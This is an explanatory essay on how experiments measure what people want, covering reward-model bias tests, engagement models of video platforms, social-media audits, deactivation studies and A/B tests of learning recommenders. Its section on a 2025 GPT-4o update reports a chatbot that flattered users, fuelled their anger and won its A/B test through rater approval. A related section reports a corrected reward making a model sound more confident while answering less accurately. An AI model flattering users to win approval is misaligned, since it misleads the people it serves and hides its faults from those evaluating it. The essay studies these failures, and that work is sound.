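A controlled pair isolates one feature only if the rewrite changes nothing else. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the longer answer adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. This rewrite contains new information and more technical language as well as more words, so a reward model may score it higher for reasons other than length.

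In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that language models also correct typing errors when asked to change something else. They demonstrated this with film reviews, using a feature that should not matter, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, and −5.6 after it was rewritten to start with a consonant. This would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but the rewrite had also corrected the typos.

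Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. When the model changed the review back to start with a vowel, the review again scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both without typos, gives the correct effect of zero. With this method, the apparent effect of length on the scores of several leading reward models was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short answers.

Rewriting twice works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score separately from the feature under study. Length may violate the first condition, because a model can add facts when it lengthens an answer but has to leave some out when it shortens one. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used the double rewrite, but it cannot remove this kind of difference.

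*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a control condition for some features. To study wordiness, for example, it subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite from the effect of a wordier one. It also estimates the changes common to different kinds of rewrite, so that engineers don't mistake them for the feature.

### Training on the corrected pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewriting to correct the reward models. They took pairs from the training data, added one of the five features to the answer that raters had rejected, and trained the models to keep scoring that answer lower. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and it fell most for vagueness and jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

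The new pairs introduced their own confounder, because the added feature always appeared in the worse answer. A model trained on them could learn that lists are bad, even where readers find lists useful. Adding the feature to the better answer in some pairs, or having people rate the new pairs, would weaken this false connection.

Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward that penalised long answers, then repeated the training without the penalty as a control. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also sounded more confident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The changes in confidence and accuracy did not occur in the control runs, so the penalty caused them.

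Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether correcting a reward removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. A model trained on the corrected reward writes different answers from those in the test, and the new bias may appear only in those new answers. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule this out. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence, agreement and accuracy in the resulting answers.

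## Why a controlled experiment still needs a measure of what people want

Large platforms constantly run randomised experiments, yet many people regret the time they spend on these platforms. This suggests that missing control groups are not the whole problem. Part of the explanation may be that platforms earn money from attention. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) set that aside in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which starts from the same puzzle. They argue that even a platform whose only aim was to make its users happy would go wrong if it judged their happiness by their behaviour.

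A control group shows only how a change affects the outcome the experimenter measures, such as minutes of viewing in the autoplay experiment.

### A user with two systems

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user watches videos one after another. Her considered self, which they call system 2, gets an average value v from each video and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, she still wants another with probability q. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her, but she may not stop. With probability p, a video appeals to her impulsive self, system 1, and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

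She wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that, she watches another p/(1 − p) on average, and each of these costs her W. Therefore:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user then wants five videos and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

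| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (p) varies, engagement is highest exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. If p rises any further, the user is better off not opening the app, and in the model she abruptly stops using it.

Suppose the platform runs a perfect experiment comparing a recommender with p = 0.5 to one with p = 0.75. It correctly finds that the second one lengthens sessions from six videos to eight. The user's benefit falls from 4 to 2, but the results don't show this. A third recommender, with p = 0 and videos interesting enough to raise q to 0.875, also produces sessions of eight videos, but its users get a benefit of 8. In an experiment scored on session length, the second and third recommenders would get the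 same score.

Moreish content can be good for people. If videos that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, the user's benefit rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Engagement rises throughout, so it is a good guide to the user's benefit only until p reaches about 0.55.

Engagement can also mislead when the user isn't impulsive. A repair tutorial spread over ten videos might have v = 1.4, q = 0.9 and p = 0, which gives the user a benefit of 4. A better tutorial that needed only five videos would give her a benefit of 5.

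If sessions get longer while fewer people visit the app, its content is probably becoming more moreish, because in the model the considered self decides whether to open the app at all. This sign is less reliable if people open the app out of habit or come across its videos embedded in other apps.

### A chatbot update that did well in its A/B test

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

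Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the model, and results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good too. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch checks tested specifically for flattery. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, and later concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

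Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI trained the model partly on the same kind of rating that it used in the test. Shapira and colleagues showed that such training can amplify people's preference for agreement. In the test, the extra approval then looks like an improvement. A larger control group would only have measured that approval more precisely.

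OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no figures for the separate effects. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The length of the test may have mattered as well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user might enjoy hearing that her business plan is brilliant but tire of the praise within a week, so a longer test might have revealed the problem even with the same kind of ratings. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before a launch, and to let testers' doubts block the launch even when the A/B results look good.

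### Asking people about each post

Asking people whether they want to see an item is the most direct alternative to watching what they do with it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. Milli had also led the earlier study of Twitter users who switched features off.

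In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Since each person rated both sets, differences between people could not explain any difference in ratings between the two sets.

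Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline. But participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets, and those it chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger.

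Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's timeline, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline, and tweets by the other side were rarer. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly a deliberate preference. In the Facebook audits described earlier, by contrast, users hardly favoured their own race when they said what they wanted.

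The simulated timeline also helps test a common objection to surveys, that people give answers they think others will approve of. Some participants may have turned down angry tweets because they felt they ought to. But if they had only been trying to look good, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents too.

People also misjudge the reasons for their choices, as when participants in Wu's chatbot experiment defended answers they had not chosen. The audit partly avoided this problem by asking people whether they wanted a tweet, not why. It could not avoid fatigue, because participants answered several questions about each of about twenty tweets. They also had to read every tweet, whereas people scrolling through a timeline skip most of them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The simulated timeline could draw on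 only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked. With more tweets to choose from, people might have welcomed civil ones from the other political side.

### Paying people to stay away

People may not know how they would feel with less of something until they try it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) cites a study whose participants expected 20 minutes on Facebook to improve their mood, but it made them feel worse. Allcott and colleagues' own experiment, published in 2020, is the deactivation study that Morewedge and colleagues rely on.

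Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks around the American elections of November 2018. About 61% asked for less than $102. The researchers paid a random group of these people $102 to deactivate and used the rest of them as a control group. More than 90% of the paid group complied, and fewer than 2% of participants failed to finish the main survey at the end.

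Deactivating Facebook freed an average of an hour a day and improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. About 80% of the people who deactivated said it had been good for them. But participants still wanted substantial payment to give up Facebook for another four weeks. In a sample weighted to resemble American users, the median price for the first four weeks had been $100.

The survey answers suggest that people would be better off with less Facebook, while the prices suggest that it is worth about $100 a month to them. Allcott and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. Well-being does not cover everything people care about, and someone may want to follow the news even though it makes her anxious. In the experiment, knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations among those who deactivated. Earlier research has also shown that prices are easy to manipulate, and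 they may partly reflect the disadvantage of being the only one of one's friends to leave.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, repeated the idea on a much larger scale before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay away for the first week only. They gave the control group a short break so that all participants would know the study was about deactivation. The group with the longer break then had less reason to report an improvement just because the researchers seemed to expect one.

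The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. An effect of 0.060 would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd.

Deactivation changes more than one thing at a time. Data from some participants' phones showed that about three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of that freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The experiment therefore compared Facebook and Instagram largely with their competitors. By contrast, participants in the 2018 study reported spending the time offline, for example with friends or watching television. Deactivation also removes friends' posts, news and advertisements along with the ranking, so an engineer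 cannot tell from the result which part of the product to change.

Few people agree to take part in such a study. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the larger study, and about two in a thousand ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the participants to resemble other users in politics, education and use of the platform, among other things. This weighting does not help if people willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week get less out of it than similar people who are unwilling.

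### Choices made in advance

Some behaviour reveals more about people's considered preferences because they choose it before they are tempted. The owner of the smart pantry made such a choice when she bought small bags of Doritos. People can do the same online by setting a time limit or adding break reminders to their feed.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms count these choices. If more people add break reminders as a platform raises engagement, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off. The 2018 deactivation study contains some evidence of this kind. People who had spent four weeks without Facebook were more likely than the control group to click on an email about tools for limiting their use, and 5% of them still had their accounts deactivated nine weeks after the experiment.

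A platform can also randomly assign breaks and see who leaves. In the earlier example, two recommenders both produced sessions of eight videos, one because its videos were moreish and the other because they were interesting. Suppose a break after every video always gives the considered self a chance to stop. Sessions would then shrink to five videos with the first recommender and stay at eight with the second. Real breaks annoy people, so some would leave even though they wanted to continue, and the platform would have to allow for that.

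Not setting a limit is much weaker evidence of what someone wants than setting one, because people set limits only if they know they have a problem and can find the setting. Those who set limits may be unusual in both respects.

Choices made in advance avoid the pull of the moment, but they can also be mistaken because they depend on a forecast. In October 2018, Allcott and colleagues asked both of their groups to name a price for staying off Facebook in the four weeks after the main experiment, and asked again when those weeks began. Both groups' prices could have changed with time, but the price fell by up to 14% more among people who had just spent four weeks without Facebook. They had apparently overestimated how much they would want it back.

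### Surveys inside a ranking trial

A platform choosing between rankings needs to measure what people want in an experiment that changes only the ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this from outside the platforms. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a control group saw the platforms' usual rankings, and everyone else saw one of five alternatives designed to reduce hostility between political camps or inform people about the news. One version moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added posts from 95 news sources.

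Across all five alternative rankings combined, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. An index of the quality of people's recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 standard deviations. If X had run the trial and looked only at time spent, it would have counted the new rankings as an improvement. The decline in the index is not specific to X, so people's experience there may not have worsened, but X could not have used time spent to find out whether it had.

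The trial also shows that what users want may differ from what is good for society. An index of polarisation, based largely on how much colder people felt towards the other party than towards their own, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The version that added news reduced it by 0.044 but worsened people's reported experience by 0.068, the largest decline that Stray and colleagues highlight. They do not know why, but suggest that the news may have upset people or displaced posts they valued. A platform would have to decide how to weigh lower polarisation against a worse experience, and it could not settle this by surveying users about their experience.

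By the sample-size formula given earlier, a simple comparison would need about 11,000 people per arm to detect an effect as small as 0.038 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they combined the five alternatives and adjusted for people's answers from before the trial.

Keeping people in the study was also difficult. The first survey had 16,823 responses, the second 5,700 and the third 3,739. People who dropped out did not differ significantly from the rest in the characteristics the researchers checked, but they may have differed in how they felt about their feeds. Recruitment was expensive too. According to *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, the team had budgeted $20 for each installation of the extension, but advertising on social media cost $50 to $90, so they turned to market research firms instead.

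### Correcting millions of predictions with a few thousand answers

Platforms can survey their own users far more cheaply, but they will always have many more clicks than survey answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. The participants saw much unused potential in signals other than engagement, and named the quantity and quality of the data among the main barriers to using them.

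Even a few survey answers can help a platform interpret its engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend. Suppose users say they want to watch five videos per session on average, and the logs show that they watch eight. In the two-system model, 1/(1 − q) is then 5 and p/(1 − p) is 3, so q = 0.8 and p = 0.75. If people report their wishes accurately, the platform can now estimate p and q separately, which it could not do from the logs alone. It still does not know v, the value of a video to the user, so it cannot calculate how much the user benefits. It also should not simply minimise unwanted time, because it could do that by driving users away.

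The same idea works for individual videos. Suppose a recommender predicts that 60% of viewers will finish a typical gossip video and that 60% will finish a typical science video. The platform asks a random sample of viewers whether the video was worth their time, and 30% say yes for gossip and 70% for science. With 1,000 answers for each, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Those two percentages are enough for the platform to rank millions of science videos above gossip videos with the same predicted engagement. Such a broad correction would rank an unusually good gossip video too low, and a finer correction would need more answers.

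Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses a one-question survey, shown in a random selection of viewing sessions, to ask people how well the video they just watched matches their interests. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main recommender's predictions of engagement. Facebook then moves videos moderately up or down the ranking according to the predicted answers. When Meta's older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model.

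Most people ignore surveys, so Meta also weights the answers to correct for who replies, much like the correction for exposure. If 10% of light users reply but only 2% of heavy users do, each heavy user's answer counts five times as much as a light user's. But if the heavy users who most regret their viewing are the least likely to reply, the weighted answers will still be too favourable, and the platform cannot detect this from the replies.

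The choice of question matters as much as the number of answers. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 responses. One asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and their answers raised the accuracy of predicting whether they came back the next day from 78% to 83%. Answers to another question, whether the video was worth their time, did not improve the prediction. The researchers built the question about returning into a ranking system, and in a 14-day trial people visited slightly more often and reported less content.

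Their choice suits a platform that wants people to come back. It is less clearly right for one that wants to know what people would choose on reflection, because a person who cannot resist celebrity gossip can truthfully answer that she is very likely to return for more. The question about time asks people to judge a video's value. It may have failed to predict return because the answers were noisy, or because people often return for videos they do not consider worth their time. Answers to the two questions were correlated at 0.63, so they overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable.

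In Meta's trial of the interest model with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But if the ratings came from the same question the model was trained on, part of the gain may reflect the model choosing videos that score well on that question rather than videos viewers want, much as OpenAI's model got approval by flattering users. A platform can guard against this by training on one question and testing with a different measure, such as whether people thought the video was worth their time or whether they left when given a randomly assigned break.

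## What happens when the experiment's data retrain the model

A control group is hard to isolate on a platform that retrains its recommender every day, because what one group does today affects what the other group sees tomorrow. In the autoplay trial, 70% of viewers continue to the next episode with autoplay on and 40% with it off. Each night, the service retrains its recommender on viewing from both groups. If the groups are equally large and the model has no input for the autoplay setting, it learns that 55% of viewers continue, which is true of neither group. Series that viewers let run with autoplay on also move up the rankings for everyone. By the second week, the control group still has autoplay off, but its recommendations partly reflect viewing with autoplay on.

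When a platform tests two versions of a recommendation algorithm at once, each version can learn from data produced by the other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. The platform wants to compare everyone having the new version with everyone having the old one. After a full launch, the new version would learn from its own users, so the trial should include that feedback. It should exclude feedback between the versions, which would end when one replaced the other.

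Brennan and colleagues looked for such leaks in a trial on a recommender with millions of users. The trial assigned whole countries to treatment or control, and the treatment promoted recently published content. The recommendation rule did not change in the control countries, but people there engaged more with new content if their country's tastes overlapped more with those of treated countries. In treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. This suggests that the control countries benefited from what the recommender had learned elsewhere. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, which Brennan and colleagues do not consider fully rigorous.

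### When the worse recommender wins

Shared data can reverse a trial's result. Suppose people click on video A 5% of the time and on video B 10% of the time. A greedy recommender always shows whichever video has done better so far. If the first few people who see B happen not to click, it keeps showing A and gets clicks on only 5% of visits. A bandit algorithm that picks a video at random on 10% of visits soon collects enough data to favour B. It then shows B on 95% of visits and gets clicks on 9.75% of all visits.

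If the two recommenders share their data, the greedy one also learns that B is better. It then shows B every time and reaches 10%, so it wins the trial by 0.25 percentage points. But if the platform launches the greedy recommender and retires the other, nothing explores any more. The next time a good video has an unlucky start, the greedy recommender will miss it.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that sharing data between two algorithms can, in general, reverse the result of an experiment comparing them. They measure regret, the reward an algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. A greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with an algorithm that explores. The measured difference between the two therefore wrongly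 favours the greedy algorithm, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. Between the thousandth and the millionth recommendation, the true gap grows about a thousandfold, while the measured gap roughly doubles.

Sharing data does not reverse the result when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, since the exploration lowers that algorithm's own performance. Engineers can check for a reversal as they gradually move users to the apparent winner. If overall performance falls as the winner's share of users rises, they should distrust the comparison. The proofs cover simple algorithms choosing among a few fixed options, so they show that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen on real platforms.

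### A campaign to send people to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports what happened when one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, tried to reduce late-night viewing in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. From 29 April to 6 May, whenever a user in this group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small constant to the scores of the reminder videos, which made them more likely to appear. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder appeared. The control group kept the usual ranking, in which a reminder could still appear if it scored highly enough without the boost.

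Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 controls. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of treated users and 2.3% of controls. Treated users' late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and their total use was 2.18% higher, or a little over two minutes a day at the platform's average of 1.8 hours. Their time on live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking does not select, did not change.

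The effects outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. If the assignment affected use only by showing people a reminder, a single video, generally under thirty seconds long, raised late-night use by 93% among the people it reached. Luo and colleagues consider the effect too large and too lasting to come from a one-time change in content, and conclude that the recommender adapted.

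They call the mechanism forced exploration. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in celebrities seldom shows her any, so she has few chances to correct it. The signals she gives may be too weak to change its policy, a situation they call an inaction zone. The campaign put a celebrity in her feed, and her reaction gave the recommender stronger evidence. It then showed her more related kinds of videos, even after the boost ended.

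The treated users' feeds changed in a way that fits this account. Over the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of their recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share, while news, cars and books took up smaller shares. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain most. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%.

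Staying up later could produce a similar shift even if the platform's recommender learned nothing new about the user. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who watch more at 3 a.m. may see more of whatever it usually recommends at that hour. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the recommender had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are within the margin of error.

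The trial randomised the boost but not whether the recommender could learn from people's responses to it. The platform could have separated the effect of the boost from that of the learning by adding a third group, showing its members the reminders but keeping their later behaviour out of training. If their late-night use had stayed just as high for eight weeks, the recommender's learning could not have been the reason.

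### Whether the extra viewing reveals a latent preference

Luo and colleagues infer that the campaign uncovered a "latent preference" that the recommender had failed to serve. Treated users watched a larger share of the videos in their feeds in almost every category, and the researchers attribute this to a better match between videos and users.

The data would look the same if the recommender had become better at finding videos that tired people fail to switch off. The platform had started the campaign because it associated excessive late-night use with lost sleep, so more viewing at 3 a.m. is particularly weak evidence that people got what they wanted. Luo and colleagues leave open how users' welfare was affected and suggest combining such experiments with surveys. For example, the platform could have asked random members of both groups the next day whether they had stayed up later than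 they meant to.

The control group may also have changed, because the platform trains its recommender on everyone's data. Luo and colleagues argue that any such effect would have made the two groups more alike, so their estimates are lower bounds. They expect the effect to be small because only a tenth of users were treated and each user's own history has the most influence on her feed. The argument is reasonable here, but it depends on the shared data pushing both groups in the same direction. In the example with the greedy recommender, sharing data produced a difference with the wrong sign.

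### The history behind an "off" condition

Switching a feature off does not undo what people did while it was on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found evidence of this in an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

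Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved political opinions in a conservative direction. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change significantly.

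Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This group was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Of the chronological users who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, against 8.0% of those who did not switch. Switching the algorithm off did not lead people to unfollow such accounts, so their posts kept appearing. In a small sample checked after the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 9 points more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm. Seven weeks with the algorithm on had therefore changed what people saw with it off.

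The problem can be written with two settings, one for the past and one for the present. Let Y(on, off) be the average outcome for people who used the algorithm in the past and don't use it now. The total effect of having the algorithm all along then has two parts:

Y(on, on) − Y(off, off) = [Y(on, on) − Y(on, off)] + [Y(on, off) − Y(off, off)]

An experiment that switches the algorithm off measures only the effect of today's ranking (the first bracket), not the trace left by past use (the second). If the measured effect is zero, the algorithm may have had no effect, or its whole effect may be in the trace. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

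Their experiment does not measure the second bracket directly, because it did not randomly assign the feed people had used beforehand. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college graduates and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these users may also have differed in personality.

Other experiments in which people switch off a familiar feature have the same limitation. The participants who turned off Netflix's autoplay had formed their viewing habits with it on, so their viewing may differ from that of people who never had it. A platform can come closer to a neutral baseline by randomly assigning new users at sign-up, before they follow anyone. These users may still bring habits from other services.

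### People who know that the system is learning

Users can also change their behaviour because they know it trains the recommender. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built, and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. The player chose songs at random, regardless of what listeners did. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing.

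People in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and people in the second 6.4. The songs came from the same pool, so the difference reflects what people believed about the algorithm, not their taste in music. The researchers had also promised a random half of all participants personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs than the others and made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song.

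Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the instructions about listening time did not mention ratings, yet people who received them rated 3.0 fewer songs than people who were told nothing. But if participants were trying to improve their own recommendations, the instructions should have had a larger effect on those who had been promised recommendations, and the study found no clear evidence of that. Some may still have been cooperating with the researchers. Either way, the number of likes in a model's training data depends partly on what people believe about the measurement.

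The behaviour does not seem limited to the laboratory. Nearly half of the participants reported doing something similar on real platforms, such as browsing in private mode or ignoring content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

Random assignment makes users' beliefs about the algorithm similar in both arms of a trial, but the result may not hold if those beliefs change. If a platform tests a new ranking quietly and then announces that viewing time now counts for more, people may start to manage their viewing time. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, show in a mathematical model that strategic users can help a platform as long as its algorithm stays the same, because they send clearer signals. However, data collected under one algorithm then no longer reliably predict behaviour under another. Switching to a less obvious signal works only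 until users find out about it. They propose giving people less reason to manage the algorithm, for instance by letting them choose among several algorithms and give feedback directly.

### From a trial to the whole platform

The effect of a learning system can differ between a trial and a full launch even if the trial was sound. One example is Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn to read English. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-week randomised trial among children who had already interacted with at least 60 stories. The control group saw stories editors had chosen for each school grade, and the treatment group got personal recommendations in one section of the app. Engagement, a score based on whether children opened, started and finished stories, rose by 60% in that section and by 14% in the whole app.

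Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, then followed five months of deployment. Only children past an eligibility threshold received personal recommendations, so the researchers compared those just above it with those just below it. The estimated effect was 2.5 times as large as in the trial. The researchers suggest that trials of personalisation may give a lower bound on the effect at scale, whereas programmes usually lose some of their effect when they expand.

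Results from a single app are weak evidence for a general rule. The trial's 14% estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the later estimate describes children near the threshold, who may differ from the average child in the trial. The gains also came mostly in each user's first weeks, and predicted match quality fell as children used up the stories that suited them best. A two-week trial could therefore understate the effect of a launch on new users and overstate the effect on the same users half a year later. Neither study measured whether the children's reading improved.

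### Separate data and separate models

The most direct safeguard is to give each arm its own model and train it only on that arm's records. This removes the leak but leaves each model with less training data, as in the A/B test that Merkov and colleagues simulated. If the arms are unequal, the smaller arm's model may look worse only because it had less data. In a trial with 10% of users in the treatment group and 90% in the control group, the new version is trained on a ninth as much data as the old one. A platform can avoid this by comparing the treatment group with a control group of the same size and keeping the remaining 80% of users on the old version but out of the comparison.

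With separate models, both versions learn from less data than they would after a launch. If both perform worse by the same amount, the measured difference between them is still correct, but a version that needs a lot of data will be at a disadvantage. Separate models also take more resources. Li and colleagues point out that companies often run many trials in parallel, and each trial would need its own networks and counts of likes and views.

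Separating users may not be enough when the treatment also affects creators. If a platform promotes new creators in one arm, those creators compete with everyone else for the same viewers. Platforms therefore sometimes split the creators too, so that treated viewers see only treated creators. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, with 100 users and 1,000 items, this design removed the most bias in the main comparison.

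The drawback is that each viewer has fewer items to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They ran the same recommender in every arm, so any difference had to come from the design. With 10% of viewers in each arm, reducing the share of creators from 70% to 10% lowered the time people spent on unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In an arm with 2% of viewers and creators, that time fell by 29.8%. Viewing of the whole feed fell far less, but trials of this kind are usually about new content.

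A larger platform does not necessarily escape this cost. Let n be the number of items that could suit a viewer, p the share that remains in her arm, and L the expected loss in the quality of her best match. Shen and colleagues derive L for different distributions of quality, including these two:

exceptional matches are very rare (exponential distribution): L ≈ ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.58)

exceptional matches are less rare (heavy-tailed distribution): L ≈ 1 − p^(1/α)

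With p = 0.1, the first formula gives a loss of 31% for a catalogue of a thousand items and 16% for a million. In the second, the loss does not depend on the catalogue's size. It is about 21% if α is 10, and α is lower when exceptional matches are more common. Shen and colleagues advise estimating the loss before a trial and using larger arms, or another design, if it is too high.

### Assigning countries or weeks

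A platform can keep one large pool of data if it assigns clusters, such as countries, instead of individuals, so that people who influence each other's recommendations are in the same arm. French viewers' behaviour then mostly affects other French viewers, who all have the same version. The trial of recently published content suggests that some of the effect still reaches Belgium. Estimates are also less precise, since a few dozen countries provide much less independent evidence than millions of people. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, clustering removed less bias than separating the data did, but it did not add the bias that comes from having less data.

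Another option is to give everyone the new version in some periods and the old version in others, which engineers call a switchback experiment. The two versions never run at the same time, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next. A shopper may see a product under one version and buy it under the other. Demand also changes for reasons unrelated to the version, as umbrella sales do when it rains. If the model was trained on last week's data, the version that ran last week still influences it. Retraining from a fixed starting point at every switch would remove that influence, but people would still be following the accounts they had added in the meantime. This design therefore suits effects that fade within hours better than those that build up over weeks.

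### Long holdouts and labelled logs

Measuring slow effects requires a control group that lasts. In a long-term holdout, a platform keeps a small random group on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. If the researchers in the sleep-reminder study had stopped measuring on the campaign's last day, they would not have seen that late-night use persisted.

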